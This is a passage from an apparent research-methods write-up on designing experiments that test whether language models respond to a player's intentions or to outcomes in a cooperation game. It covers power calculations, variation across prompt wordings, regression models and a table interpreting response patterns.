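For the restricted choice, suppose the model cooperates 60% of the time when the other player picked R over T and 10% when that player picked R over K. When the computer draws R, the rates are 48% with T as the alternative and 40% with K. Changing the alternative therefore shifts the cooperation rate by 50 percentage points when a player picks and by 8 when the computer draws. The 42-point difference is attributed to the player's choice.

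Real models won't match any rule perfectly. Han and colleagues found that models departed from the nearest standard rule in about 7% to 21% of rounds. If these departures were random slips, an agent that otherwise followed only intentions would have an intention effect of about 85 points at the 7% rate and 58 at the 21% rate, instead of 100.

### How many trials and how many prompts

Suppose researchers want to tell a cooperation rate of 80% from one of 90%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent trials they need in each condition is approximately

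n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.8 · 0.2 + 0.9 · 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

or about 200. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses an approximation of this kind. Larger differences need fewer trials, about 40 per condition to tell 10% from 35%. An interaction of 10 points needs about 410, because the errors in all four rates add up. All eight conditions with 200 trials each come to 1,600 replies per model for each version of the game.

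Sending one prompt 200 times shows only how the model responds to that wording, so the 200 responses are not independent trials of how it treats intentions in general. Himmelreich sent one version of the trolley question to GPT-4o 1,000 times and got "Yes" 30% of the time, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. When he described the situation in full or asked whether pulling the lever was permissible, the rate was 99% or 100%, which more samples of the original prompt would not have revealed.

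Lin calls it pseudoreplication to treat repeated replies from one model as if they came from different participants, and advises researchers to base the sample size on independent units such as distinct prompts. But *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers who take only one reply per prompt can mistake random variation between replies for an effect of the prompt's wording.

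A reasonable compromise is to use 20 wordings with 10 replies each, and the same 20 wordings in every condition. If a wording makes the model more cooperative in every condition, that shift cancels out when researchers compare conditions, unless it pushes the rates close to 0% or 100%. The intention effect itself can still vary across wordings. If its standard deviation were 15 points, 20 wordings would estimate the average effect to within about 9 points. An estimate from 200 replies to a single wording could be off by 30 points, even though its calculated margin of error would be only 5.

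The regression can include this variation. For wording *w*, it becomes

log-odds of cooperation = a + b · I + c · O + d · I · O + u_w + v_w · I

where *u_w* is how much more cooperative the wording makes the model overall, and *v_w* is how much it changes the response to intention. The outcome effect and the interaction can vary between wordings in the same way. Lin warns that some standard methods understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 20 independent groups, which is another reason to write at least 20 wordings.

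When a study compares many models across several versions of the game, some differences will look significant by chance. Lin recommends choosing one or a few main comparisons before collecting data and treating the rest as exploratory. The intention effect in the one-shot version is the natural main comparison, if the pilot shows a large enough difference between CC and DD.

### Interpreting the patterns

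The upper part of the table gives ideal patterns in the four crossed conditions. The last three rows add the results of the restricted choice.

| Response pattern | Intention effect | Outcome effect | Interaction | Explanations left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C, D, D | 100 | 0 | 0 | reciprocating intentions; copying the stated pick; judging the player's character; protecting future points in repeated play |
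| C, D, C, D | 0 | 100 | 0 | copying the realised move; reciprocating gains and losses; disliking unequal payoffs |
| C, C, C, D | 50 | 50 | −100 | tolerance; leniency prompted by the word "switched" |
| C, D, D, D | 50 | 50 | +100 | punishing either kind of accident; distrusting any switched move |
| C, half C, half C, D | 50 | 50 | 0 | weighing both in every trial; following intentions in some wordings and outcomes in others |
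| D in all four | 0 | 0 | 0 | selfishness; obeying an instruction to maximise points; misunderstanding the payoffs |
| C in all four | 0 | 0 | 0 | unconditional generosity; maximising the players' total |
| half C in all four | 0 | 0 | 0 | preferring one letter; answering at random |
| C, C, D, D, but same response to R over K and R over T | 100 | 0 | 0 | copying the stated pick; not working out what the player turned down; caring about intentions only when payoffs are unequal |
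| C, C, D, D, and the alternative to R matters only when a player picks | 100 | 0 | 0 | reciprocating intentions; judging the player's character; applying what the model has read about such experiments |
| C, C, D, D, and the alternative to R matters equally when a computer draws | 100 | 0 | 0 | copying the stated pick, combined with a contrast effect |
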